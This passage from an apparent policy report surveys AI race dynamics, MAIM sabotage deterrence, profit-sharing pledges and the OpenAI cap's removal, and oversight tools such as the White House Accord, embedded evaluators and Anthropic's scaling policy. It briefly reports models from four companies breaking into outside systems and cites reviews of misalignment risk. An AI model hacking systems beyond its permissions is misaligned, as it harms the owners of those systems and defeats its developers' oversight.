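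Racing between states would also make the underlying problem harder to solve. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a race would reduce the time available for alignment work, take money and people away from safety research, and encourage secrecy, which makes public debate harder. The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 survey counted 72 projects aiming at general AI in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these could afford today's largest training runs, so the high cost of frontier AI helps by keeping the number of serious racers much smaller.

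Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, published by the research organisation RAND, say that an all-out race arises because states expect the first to reach general AI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the United States and its AI industry resilient enough to withstand a rival getting there first. Neither government would need to gamble on winning the race if both believed they could survive coming second.

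### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that no great power will stand by while a rival approaches superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of it, the rival can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone may die. Other states have a reason to sabotage the project in either case. The three expect that because each side knows this, neither will dare to try to build superintelligence. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

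The sabotage would escalate in stages. Spies would learn what a rival was building, and hackers or insiders would then quietly corrupt its training runs. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply could follow, then missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary, since data centres are easy to disrupt and very hard to bury. They recommend building data centres far from cities, agreeing not to fortify them, and letting rivals inspect them to prevent attacks on those that only run chatbots.

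They reject three alternatives. They think armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a voluntary halt, and that rivals would ignore a treaty nobody could verify. A secret American project to build superintelligence first would be visible from space and would invite attack. They also fear that officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because losing to a rival seemed worse. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton thought three in a million was the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere.

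In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney dispute the comparison with nuclear weapons. They list what made nuclear deterrence reliable, including an unmistakable trigger, warning in time to respond and near-certainty about who attacked. AI progress is gradual and hard to see from outside, and sabotage may fail or only delay a project. The saboteur may also fear the consequences. In 2018 the American government said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a state that attacked an American data centre would risk war to prevent something that might never happen.

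In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that MAIM relies on prevention, so it doesn't need a guaranteed counterattack or even certainty about who was responsible. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The clear trigger they propose is a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help. They expect this process to take months or years to reach superintelligence, long enough for a rival to intervene.

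That trigger now looks less clear than it did in 2025, because AI already speeds up Anthropic's research while people still make the most important contributions. If people's share of the research shrinks a little every month, there will be no particular day when the trigger is crossed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that rivals can't reliably see each other's progress. METR's November assessment supports this objection, because it relied on internal evidence that Anthropic mostly withheld from the public. A foreign spy agency might steal that evidence, but it would then have to interpret it correctly, probably in a hurry.

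Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise an objection that is harder to answer. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop voluntarily. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still force a state determined to race to spend heavily on defence and push it towards less dangerous methods. That seems right, but these effects would slow a rival more than deter it. Covert sabotage has a further weakness as a deterrent, because a state that blames a failed training run on a software bug learns nothing about its rival's resolve.

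Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they say that the danger of attack comes from the race itself, whether or not anyone endorses MAIM. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman similarly concluded in "The Manhattan Trap" that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose by raising the risks of great-power war, loss of control of AI and damage to liberal democracy. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. His approach would be harder for governments that distrust each other, but an error of judgment in offering reassurance is much less dangerous than one in launching an attack.

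### What Washington and Beijing said

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments had a chance to respond to a proposal for restraint. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies, and eventually countries, to slow frontier AI development so that safety work could catch up. He also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world and asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

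On Sunday the state-run *Global Times* dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned the same day that "certain nations and organizations" could now use AI to find software weaknesses on a large scale, threatening China's critical infrastructure. On Monday Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. President Trump called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He and China's leader, Xi Jinping, were due to meet ten days later, with AI governance expected on the agenda.

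The dispute over chip restrictions is a good example of the security dilemma. Amodei presented the restrictions as a way to keep a dangerous technology in safer hands, and Beijing saw them as an attempt to hold China down. A few days earlier, American agencies had accused Chinese developers of copying capabilities from American models, and China's Commerce Ministry responded by accusing the United States of seeking a monopoly. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked how China was supposed to cooperate on safety while the United States restricted its access to computing power: "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

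Neither government rejected cooperation in principle. Guo said that all parties should work together, and Xi has called for a global framework for AI governance, though one built among developing countries. But a country will find a proposal to slow down together much harder to accept from someone who also proposes to keep it behind. Amodei may be right about the dangers of a Chinese lead, but he may also have made cooperation in the stag hunt harder, because a rival that expects to stay in second place gains less from slowing down together.

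### Is there really a race?

Some people think the AI race is partly a story companies tell because it is useful to them. Landemore and Tang say that "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument American companies and officials use against binding regulation. The same argument can be used against any rule, good or bad, since almost every rule causes some delay.

China may also have a different goal from the United States. Di Dongsheng, in *China's AI Strategy*, contrasts an American quest for superintelligence with a Chinese emphasis on specialised systems that bring practical returns. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst of Chinese technology policy who introduces the essay, agrees that China's leaders have so far seemed to prefer the practical approach. Di still wants China to compete, using subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI, but a country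 could lose that contest for customers and influence and still survive. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly argues that countries should compete for the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country could lose even if it built the best model.

The cynics also distrust calls for a slowdown. They suspect that the leading companies want protection from competitors, and they question the timing. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, reports that some readers took Amodei's essay for a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. He considers Amodei mostly honest, but observes that the American companies would lose little from a slowdown while China is too far behind to catch up.

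Whatever the companies' motives, the rivalry between them is easy to document without relying on speeches. For example, a clause lets OpenAI loosen its safety requirements in response to a rival's release. There is much weaker evidence that Beijing is racing towards superintelligence, and Americans who treat this as fact are guessing. The guess is plausible, because Chinese policy could change quickly and Chen's essay shows that Chinese security officials already regard American AI as a threat.

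The guess can also be self-fulfilling. In the stag hunt, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With the payoffs given earlier, an American official who thinks there is a 70% chance that China would hold back should favour pacing. If a lobbyist persuades the official that the chance is 60%, racing becomes the better choice, even though nothing has changed in Chinese laboratories. Chinese officials who see the United States speed up then have a good reason to do the same.

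## How could AI research be directed toward benefit, and the gains shared?

A government can fund safer or more useful AI without a rival's agreement. This makes public funding one of the easier tools to use in a race, where nobody wants to be the first to stop. Funding can influence what researchers invent, but it doesn't determine who profits. Most proposals for sharing the gains ask companies or governments to make promises before the profits exist.

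### Building the defences first

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that protection arrives first. Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002) because he doubted bans would work. He thought somebody would probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating machines could be fatal. But governments could still influence how fast each technology arrived, and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, he wanted them to promote vaccines, sensors and protective gear and to delay biological weapons. He called research that helps attack and defence equally "neutral" for security.

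Choosing which technologies to develop first requires a forecast. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, because it could help people defend themselves against dangerous nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. In his 2014 book he applied the same principle within AI, arguing that methods of controlling a superintelligence should be developed before the superintelligence itself. The two positions are compatible only if those methods don't take so long to develop that dangerous nanotechnology arrives first. Collingridge thought such forecasts were hopeless and would have distrusted this approach.

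Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *d/acc* (2025) for speeding up technologies that favour defence, on the condition that this does not hand more power to a central authority. Constant state surveillance of everyone might prevent many disasters, but it would not meet this condition. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which buildings already filter their air, pocket testers detect the new virus in a single breath, and any modern hospital can make the vaccine from published instructions. When 60% of people wear masks or stay at home after a positive test, the virus dies out in two months without a mandatory lockdown.

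The objection that Buterin found most compelling is that there may be too little time. Building all this might be feasible in half a century, but many people in AI safety expected AI to match humans in about three years and reach superintelligence about three years after that. On that timetable, someone also has to slow the dangerous technology. Buterin accepted this and suggested legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. This would give hospitals and power companies, for example, a strong reason to buy better defences. If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power sharply for a year or two.

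Some defensive products can cover their own costs. According to 80,000 Hours, Buterin's ideas inspired the investor Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for start-ups in this field. Public money matters most for protection that benefits everybody but that no single customer will buy, because investors are less likely to fund it.

### AI that makes workers more valuable

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue on economic grounds for redirecting AI toward pro-worker technologies, which they define as those that make human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They imagine two tools for aircraft maintenance. One leads an untrained person through each repair, so the airline no longer needs certified mechanics. The other studies a trained mechanic's photographs and test data, recommends what to check next and completes the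 paperwork, so the mechanic can take on harder faults. Both might save the airline money, but only the second keeps the mechanic's training valuable.

In 2024, for example, a Chinese delivery platform built a chatbot that speaks to customers on behalf of couriers with hearing impairments. These couriers had completed fewer orders and received worse reviews than others with similar experience. The tool closed the gap in reviews, and the couriers then outperformed their hearing colleagues because, on average, they had worked on the platform longer.

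Acemoglu and colleagues think that companies build too little of this kind of AI, partly because managers can gain by making skilled workers replaceable. Suppose a firm produces goods worth 100 and pays 40 of that to hard-to-replace specialists. A machine that cuts output to 95 and the wage bill to 25 makes the economy poorer, but it raises what is left for shareholders from 60 to 70. Developers then build the automation that such firms want. The American tax code adds to this bias by taxing firms more for hiring people than for buying software.

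The economist Joshua Gans objects that nobody can tell in advance which tools are pro-worker. Expertise commands a high price partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads expertise helps beginners but may lower experts' pay. Schools also spread expertise, and hardly anyone calls universal education anti-worker. Acemoglu and colleagues' own examples support Gans's objection. They only tentatively count an AI search tool for American patent examiners as pro-worker, because it might let examiners make deeper comparisons or might simply save labour. A grant committee judging a proposed tool would know even less, so it would do better to pay for results it can measure later, such as changes in workers' pay and tasks, than to reward proposals for being labelled pro-worker.

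The argument also relies on AI working better as an assistant to workers than as a replacement for them. Acemoglu and colleagues reason that an assistant can be useful even if it often errs, while a system that works on its own must be nearly flawless. That reason has weakened as AI agents have taken on longer jobs. The economists reply that it would be foolish to treat human-level AI as certain and abandon every other investment. Their advice is sensible as insurance, though pro-worker tools may have fewer years to pay off than they assume.

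### Four ways to pay for research

Research grants pay for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed, so people can attempt projects that are risky or would never earn money. But funders have to pick promising projects while knowing less about them than the applicants do. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the American government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which they consider enough to make a difference. Private funding is much larger, with one Japanese investor, SoftBank, promising OpenAI $30 billion. Industry also hired nearly 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Grants therefore have little chance of changing the direction of the most advanced AI research, but they can support work on neglected subjects, such as why some teams of people and AI perform worse than either would alone.

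Public computing power helps researchers whose main obstacle is the cost of hardware. A university group with free computing time can study large models without joining a company or accepting its terms, and the public body providing it can require the group to publish its results. The US government began a pilot scheme of this kind in January 2024. Researchers can also use computing power to make models more capable, so a government that doesn't choose projects carefully may only add another competitor to the AI race.

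Funders who offer prizes pay only for success, so they don't have to guess who will win. The contestants bear the financial risk, which favours those who can afford to lose money. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid $4 million in August 2025 to the winner of a contest to build AI that finds and repairs software weaknesses without human help. Acemoglu and colleagues prefer contests like this to contracts that specify every detail, but they doubt that American politics, unlike China's, would tolerate the failure of many publicly funded firms.

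An advance purchase promise commits a buyer to pay a set price for a product that meets a stated standard. It addresses what economists call the hold-up problem. Once a company has spent heavily to develop a product, governments press it to sell cheaply. Expecting this, the company invests too little or never starts. The promise fixes the price before the company invests.

### What happened when the money came

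The best-known test of a purchase promise was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) describe the terms in *Advance Market Commitments*. Each company had to offer a ten-year supply at no more than $3.50 a dose. A company that promised to supply a given share of the projected need, 200 million doses a year, earned the same share of the fund. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the need, which entitled each to $225 million on top of the price. Without this link between the bonus and capacity, a company with no competitors could have built a small factory and collected the whole fund slowly.

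By 2016 the pneumococcal vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries. The scheme has immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, but it is unclear how much of this would have happened anyway. Suitable vaccines were already in late trials when the donors made their pledge, so the money probably did more to build factories than to encourage research. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, acknowledge that they have no valid comparison for the programme as a whole. They make a partial comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which poor countries received in the same period without a purchase promise. Coverage with the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than coverage with the rotavirus vaccine. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

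Energy offers better evidence that money changes what people invent. Inventors applied for 10 American solar patents in 1972, the year before the first oil crisis, and for 218 in 1975. Popp (2003) reports in *Lessons From Patents* that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raises patenting in energy technologies by about 3.5%, with more than half of the effect occurring within five years. Patenting in most of these fields peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, as inventors found it harder to improve on earlier discoveries.

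Money meant to redirect research mostly reaches people who are already in the field. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, found that a 10% rise in natural gas prices led established clean-energy inventors to produce about 5% more inventions. Inventors whose earlier energy patents were all in fossil fuels or efficiency accounted for only about 4% of clean inventions. AI safety may be similarly limited by its supply of trained people, in which case a sudden large budget would achieve less than a smaller one that had funded training for years.

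The form of a reward also affects the kind of invention it produces. Before 1990, American law required most new coal power stations to remove 90% of the sulphur from their smoke. Inventors made the equipment cheaper to run, but nobody had a reason to make it remove more. After Congress switched to permits that companies could trade, Popp found that inventors filed fewer patents but the equipment improved, and in 1995 power stations installed 11 units that removed at least 95%. Like the old rule, a prize for passing a fixed AI safety test would probably lead developers to find the cheapest way to pass.

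Purchase promises for AI would face that difficulty too. A vaccine either protects children or it doesn't, but an AI tutor could meet a technical standard and still be useless in a classroom. As a partial remedy, Kremer and colleagues propose having users pay part of the price, since they will refuse a product that doesn't help them. Governments already buy enough to try this. American public insurance pays about 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill, and federal incentives raised the share of hospitals with electronic records from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade.

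### When the defence is also a weapon

These methods work best when a product has one main use, but a hospital and a fraudster can use the same general-purpose model. Computer security had this problem long before language models. Companies buy a program called Cobalt Strike to imitate an intruder and find weaknesses in their own networks. Criminals use pirated copies to break into other people's networks, and in June 2024 police forces working with Europol shut down 593 internet addresses that hosted such copies.

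AI that finds software weaknesses raises the same problem on a larger scale. Defenders have some advantages, since they can search their own code before releasing it and one repair protects everyone who installs it, but attackers can still target anyone who hasn't. Which side benefits more therefore depends on who gets the tool first and how quickly people apply repairs. A funder can influence both by giving the maintainers of important software early access and by paying for repairs as well as discoveries. DARPA's contest rewarded repairs, but the finalists also published their code, and an attacker can use the part that finds weaknesses.

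Buterin's air filters avoid the problem because nobody can turn one into a weapon. Research on making models follow instructions is harder to classify. It reduces the risk that a model will do something its makers didn't intend, but it also makes the model easier to sell, which helps fund the next one. Bostrom's principle is easy to apply to filters and vaccines but much harder to apply to general-purpose models, where the sensible aim may be to control who has access and when.

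Governments' largest announcements in 2025 did little to separate research that protects people from research that makes AI more capable. In February the European Commission said it wanted to raise €20 billion for very large computing centres where companies could train frontier models. In July the British government's AI Security Institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which had grown to £27 million by February 2026 with help from OpenAI and Microsoft. The Commission's money may support excellent science, but it will speed up whatever its users choose to build.

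### Pledging the windfall

Directing research toward benefit doesn't settle who will own the results. *The Windfall Clause*, by Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues, proposes a pledge with the most precise schedule for sharing them. The share of profits that a firm donates rises as those profits grow relative to the world economy, with rates that work like income tax brackets. The paper illustrates this with a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion.

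| Slice of the firm's profit, as a share of world output | Profit in the slice | Rate | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | None | 50% | $0 |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The firm would give away just under 10% of its profit. Under the schedule, firms would owe very little before that point. In a world economy of $120 trillion, roughly today's size, a firm with $1 trillion in annual profit, far more than any company has ever made, would owe $8.8 billion, or less than 1%.

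Company directors must act in the company's interest, so O'Keefe and colleagues consider whether directors could legally sign the clause. They think directors could, because courts judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. They compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked like ordinary pay at the time and later brought him more than $5.3 billion.

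*The Windfall Clause* concedes that a tax might be better overall than a voluntary agreement by companies to share their profits. But a clause can send money abroad and needs only one willing company, while a tax needs a political majority. The paper also warns that a signatory could avoid paying through clever accounting. A company that spends all its income on data centres may not even need clever accounting, since it has no profit to share.

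### Funds for citizens and for other countries

A public wealth fund that owns shares would avoid that problem. Alaska has run such a fund on its oil income for decades and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. But Alaska owned the oil, whereas no government owns the leading AI companies. In 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that large American companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value every year to a fund for all adult citizens. A company worth $500 billion would hand over $12.5 billion in shares a year, or about $50 for each of 250 million adults. That is modest, but if the fund kept the shares, it would own about 22% of the company after ten years, whether or not the company ever made a profit.

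Such a fund would help only the citizens of a country that has large AI companies to tax, and most countries have none. *Democratising AI* (2023) gives avoiding a wider gap between leading and lagging nations as one reason to share AI profits. It also argues that sharing them can be seen as compensation, because models draw their value from centuries of human writing and art. That argument gives people in countries without an AI industry a claim to the profits that doesn't depend on charity.

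Money from a Windfall Clause could reach people in other countries, but O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a firm might owe less under the clause if its combined taxes and donations became too heavy. A government that taxed the windfall first could therefore leave little for people abroad. States could prevent this by treaty, most easily while nobody knows who will win. Some proposals go further and would have governments build the most powerful AI in a joint laboratory.

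Sharing products may be easier than sharing profits, and the vaccine scheme is a precedent. With donors paying, poor countries received a type of vaccine for $3.50 or less a dose, while the American government paid $137. A similar scheme for medical or teaching software would cost rich countries much less than sharing profits, so they would be more likely to agree to it. It would also leave ownership, and the power that comes with it, unchanged.

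### What became of OpenAI's cap

OpenAI made a promise much like the Windfall Clause and then became successful enough to test it. It began in 2015 as a non-profit and created a "capped-profit" company in 2019 to attract investors. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and everything above that would belong to the non-profit. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would reach the limit only after returning $1 billion. OpenAI said that if it succeeded it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to its investors and staff. Later investors negotiated their own caps, and according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits.

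By 2023, before any investor had reached the cap on their returns, OpenAI had changed its rules to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled it in under four years. OpenAI completed a restructuring on 28 October 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* says this removed the cap altogether so that the company could raise money as other large technology firms do. SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept the old structure. The company was by then worth $500 billion. If it was worth $3 billion when the first investors bought in, their shares had gained more than 160-fold, ignoring dilution by later investors. OpenAI therefore removed the cap at about the time it would have begun to limit their returns.

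Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, reports that OpenAI's non-profit still controls the company. In the announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, puts the non-profit's stake at 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. He says the non-profit will commit $25 billion, initially to health and to protection against AI's risks. He doesn't mention the cap.

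Whether the exchange was good for the public depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that investors' capped claims had totaled $1 trillion.

| Total value OpenAI creates for its owners | Non-profit's share with the cap | Non-profit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
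| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Below about $1.35 trillion, the non-profit does better with its shares than it would have under the cap, and above that it does worse, by a widening margin. The cap was meant to deal with an extreme windfall, so OpenAI gave up the part of its promise that mattered most to anyone worried about one company becoming overwhelmingly rich.

The public had little say in this. Investors wanted the cap removed, and OpenAI needed their money. The only outsiders with the power to object were the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. They negotiated for nearly a year, and Taylor says OpenAI made several changes as a result. No official had similar power over the conditions DeepMind placed on its sale to Google, and Google abandoned them more easily. A Windfall Clause would be harder to drop if the signatory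 owed the money to named beneficiaries who could sue for it. Giving shares at the start would be safer still, because the holder wouldn't depend on a later board to honour a formula.

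## What would hold developers to safe practice?

OpenAI could drop the cap on its investors' returns because almost nobody outside the company had a right to stop it. Safety promises are weak for the same reason, since a company that promises to hold back a dangerous model can rewrite the promise once it becomes expensive. Stronger measures give outsiders the right to inspect the company, fine it or refuse it permission. The table lists measures roughly from weakest to strongest, though a mild rule that is enforced can do more than a severe one that officials ignore.

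| Instrument | What the developer has to do | Stage | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety policy | Whatever the company wrote for itself | Whichever stages the company chose | The company | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord | Set up four layers of controls and audits | Training and deployment | Its own staff and board, and an auditor it picks | Bad publicity |
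| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders lasting access to its systems and staff | Training onwards | Evaluators it picks | Bad publicity, if the evaluators can publish |
| Safety case, as OpenAI uses it | Argue from evidence that a model is safe enough for the next step | Before staff use and before release | The company | A delay, if its own reviewers insist |
| State disclosure laws | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Mostly release, with some duties on internal use | State officials | Up to $1 million a violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
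| Liability | Take reasonable care | After harm, or when harm is imminent | Courts | Damages or a court order |
| EU duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Mainly once a model is on the EU market | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover; possible withdrawal of the model |
| Licence | Satisfy a regulator first | Before training or release | The regulator | No permission to proceed |

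### Six signatures and no penalties

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord is about today's frontier models and not only about AI that far exceeds people. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The document runs to two pages, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and commits developers to four layers of control:

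1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that somebody fixes the faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and sees that the company deals with the problems.

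Banks have a similar system, in which each layer catches what the one below it missed. But bank examiners answer to a government, whereas here the company picks the auditor. Business Standard points out that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to work out standards at regular meetings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

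OpenAI released its model Astra after testers said they did not know whether it was safe. Under the accord, the outside evaluator would have taken that finding to the board committee, which would have had to make sure the company addressed it. None of the accord's four layers would have required the company to delay the release in the meantime, publish the finding or tell the government.

The accord may still do some good indirectly. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures since July by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that their models had broken into outside systems. These companies are four of the accord's six signatories, and they had already had the kind of incident they promised to prevent. If it happens again, their directors will find it hard to argue in court that they didn't know about the risk.

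### Evaluators with desks

An embedded evaluator is an independent tester with lasting, employee-like access inside an AI company. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in his September essay and said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve whole reports. The difficulty is real, because details that show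 how dangerous a model is can also show a rival how to build one.

Anthropic announced its terms for the outside evaluator METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

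Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers, and those on the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's rights afterwards, but for now the company can block publication of an outside review of one of its most serious risks.

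METR's November assessment of Anthropic did not come from these six people. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the co-founder Sam McCandlish says that the work began well before and was separate. The assessment is still the best example of how publication works when a company can redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic made its redactions to keep the evidence from speeding up other developers. METR could say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to take METR's conclusion on trust. Anthropic's reason is respectable, but an outsider cannot tell whether it accounts for every redaction.

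Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks placing evaluators inside AI companies is unsound. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors by arguing that they sit inside banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the company pays them well, they depend on it, and if they earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose its client's fraud.

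METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work, which partly answers the objection, although companies give it free use of their models. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* describes Anthropic's leaders as roughly the sole funder of the AI safety field. That is surely too strong, since other foundations pay for a good deal of it, but Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so the worry will grow.

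METR's published conclusions have been critical enough to suggest that Anthropic has not captured METR so far. Karpf's argument about power is stronger, because Anthropic gave the evaluators access and can withdraw it. A law requiring access would solve this problem, and Amodei now wants one.

### The record of voluntary promises

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other companies copied it. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they were. The company promised not to release a model until its safeguards matched its level, and to define level 4 by the time its models reached level 3.

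In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections because of the risk of biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had not kept its 2023 promise about level 4 in its original form. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated", that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy listed the abilities that would trigger level 4. The policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests of the original promise. The main version history on Anthropic's website didn't mention the change, but a linked PDF of marked-up edits showed it.

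The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists what survived. The company would publish a risk report every three to six months, keep a public roadmap of safety work, and require approval for big advances from senior officers, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought every developer should have to do. Mowshowitz called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change any of it at any time.

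Outsiders have since examined two parts of the August risk report. METR's review of the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out in October. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but cut nothing. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because of the company's safeguards. That reassurance is temporary, since Anthropic is working hardest on making its models more capable.

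The second review concerned AI that automates research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that the risk had been low, but they thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had also updated that threshold since its previous report. The update may have been an improvement, but a company that sets its own threshold, measures its models against it and can change it has many ways to conclude that its models fall below it.

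On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to build it first, of quietly weakening its pledges, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. More than 1,000 people soon signed, including Geoffrey Irving, who wants a pause, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of going faster. Some had commercial reasons to sign, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who complained that Anthropic warns the public about self-improvement and sells it to investors as a "competitive advantage".

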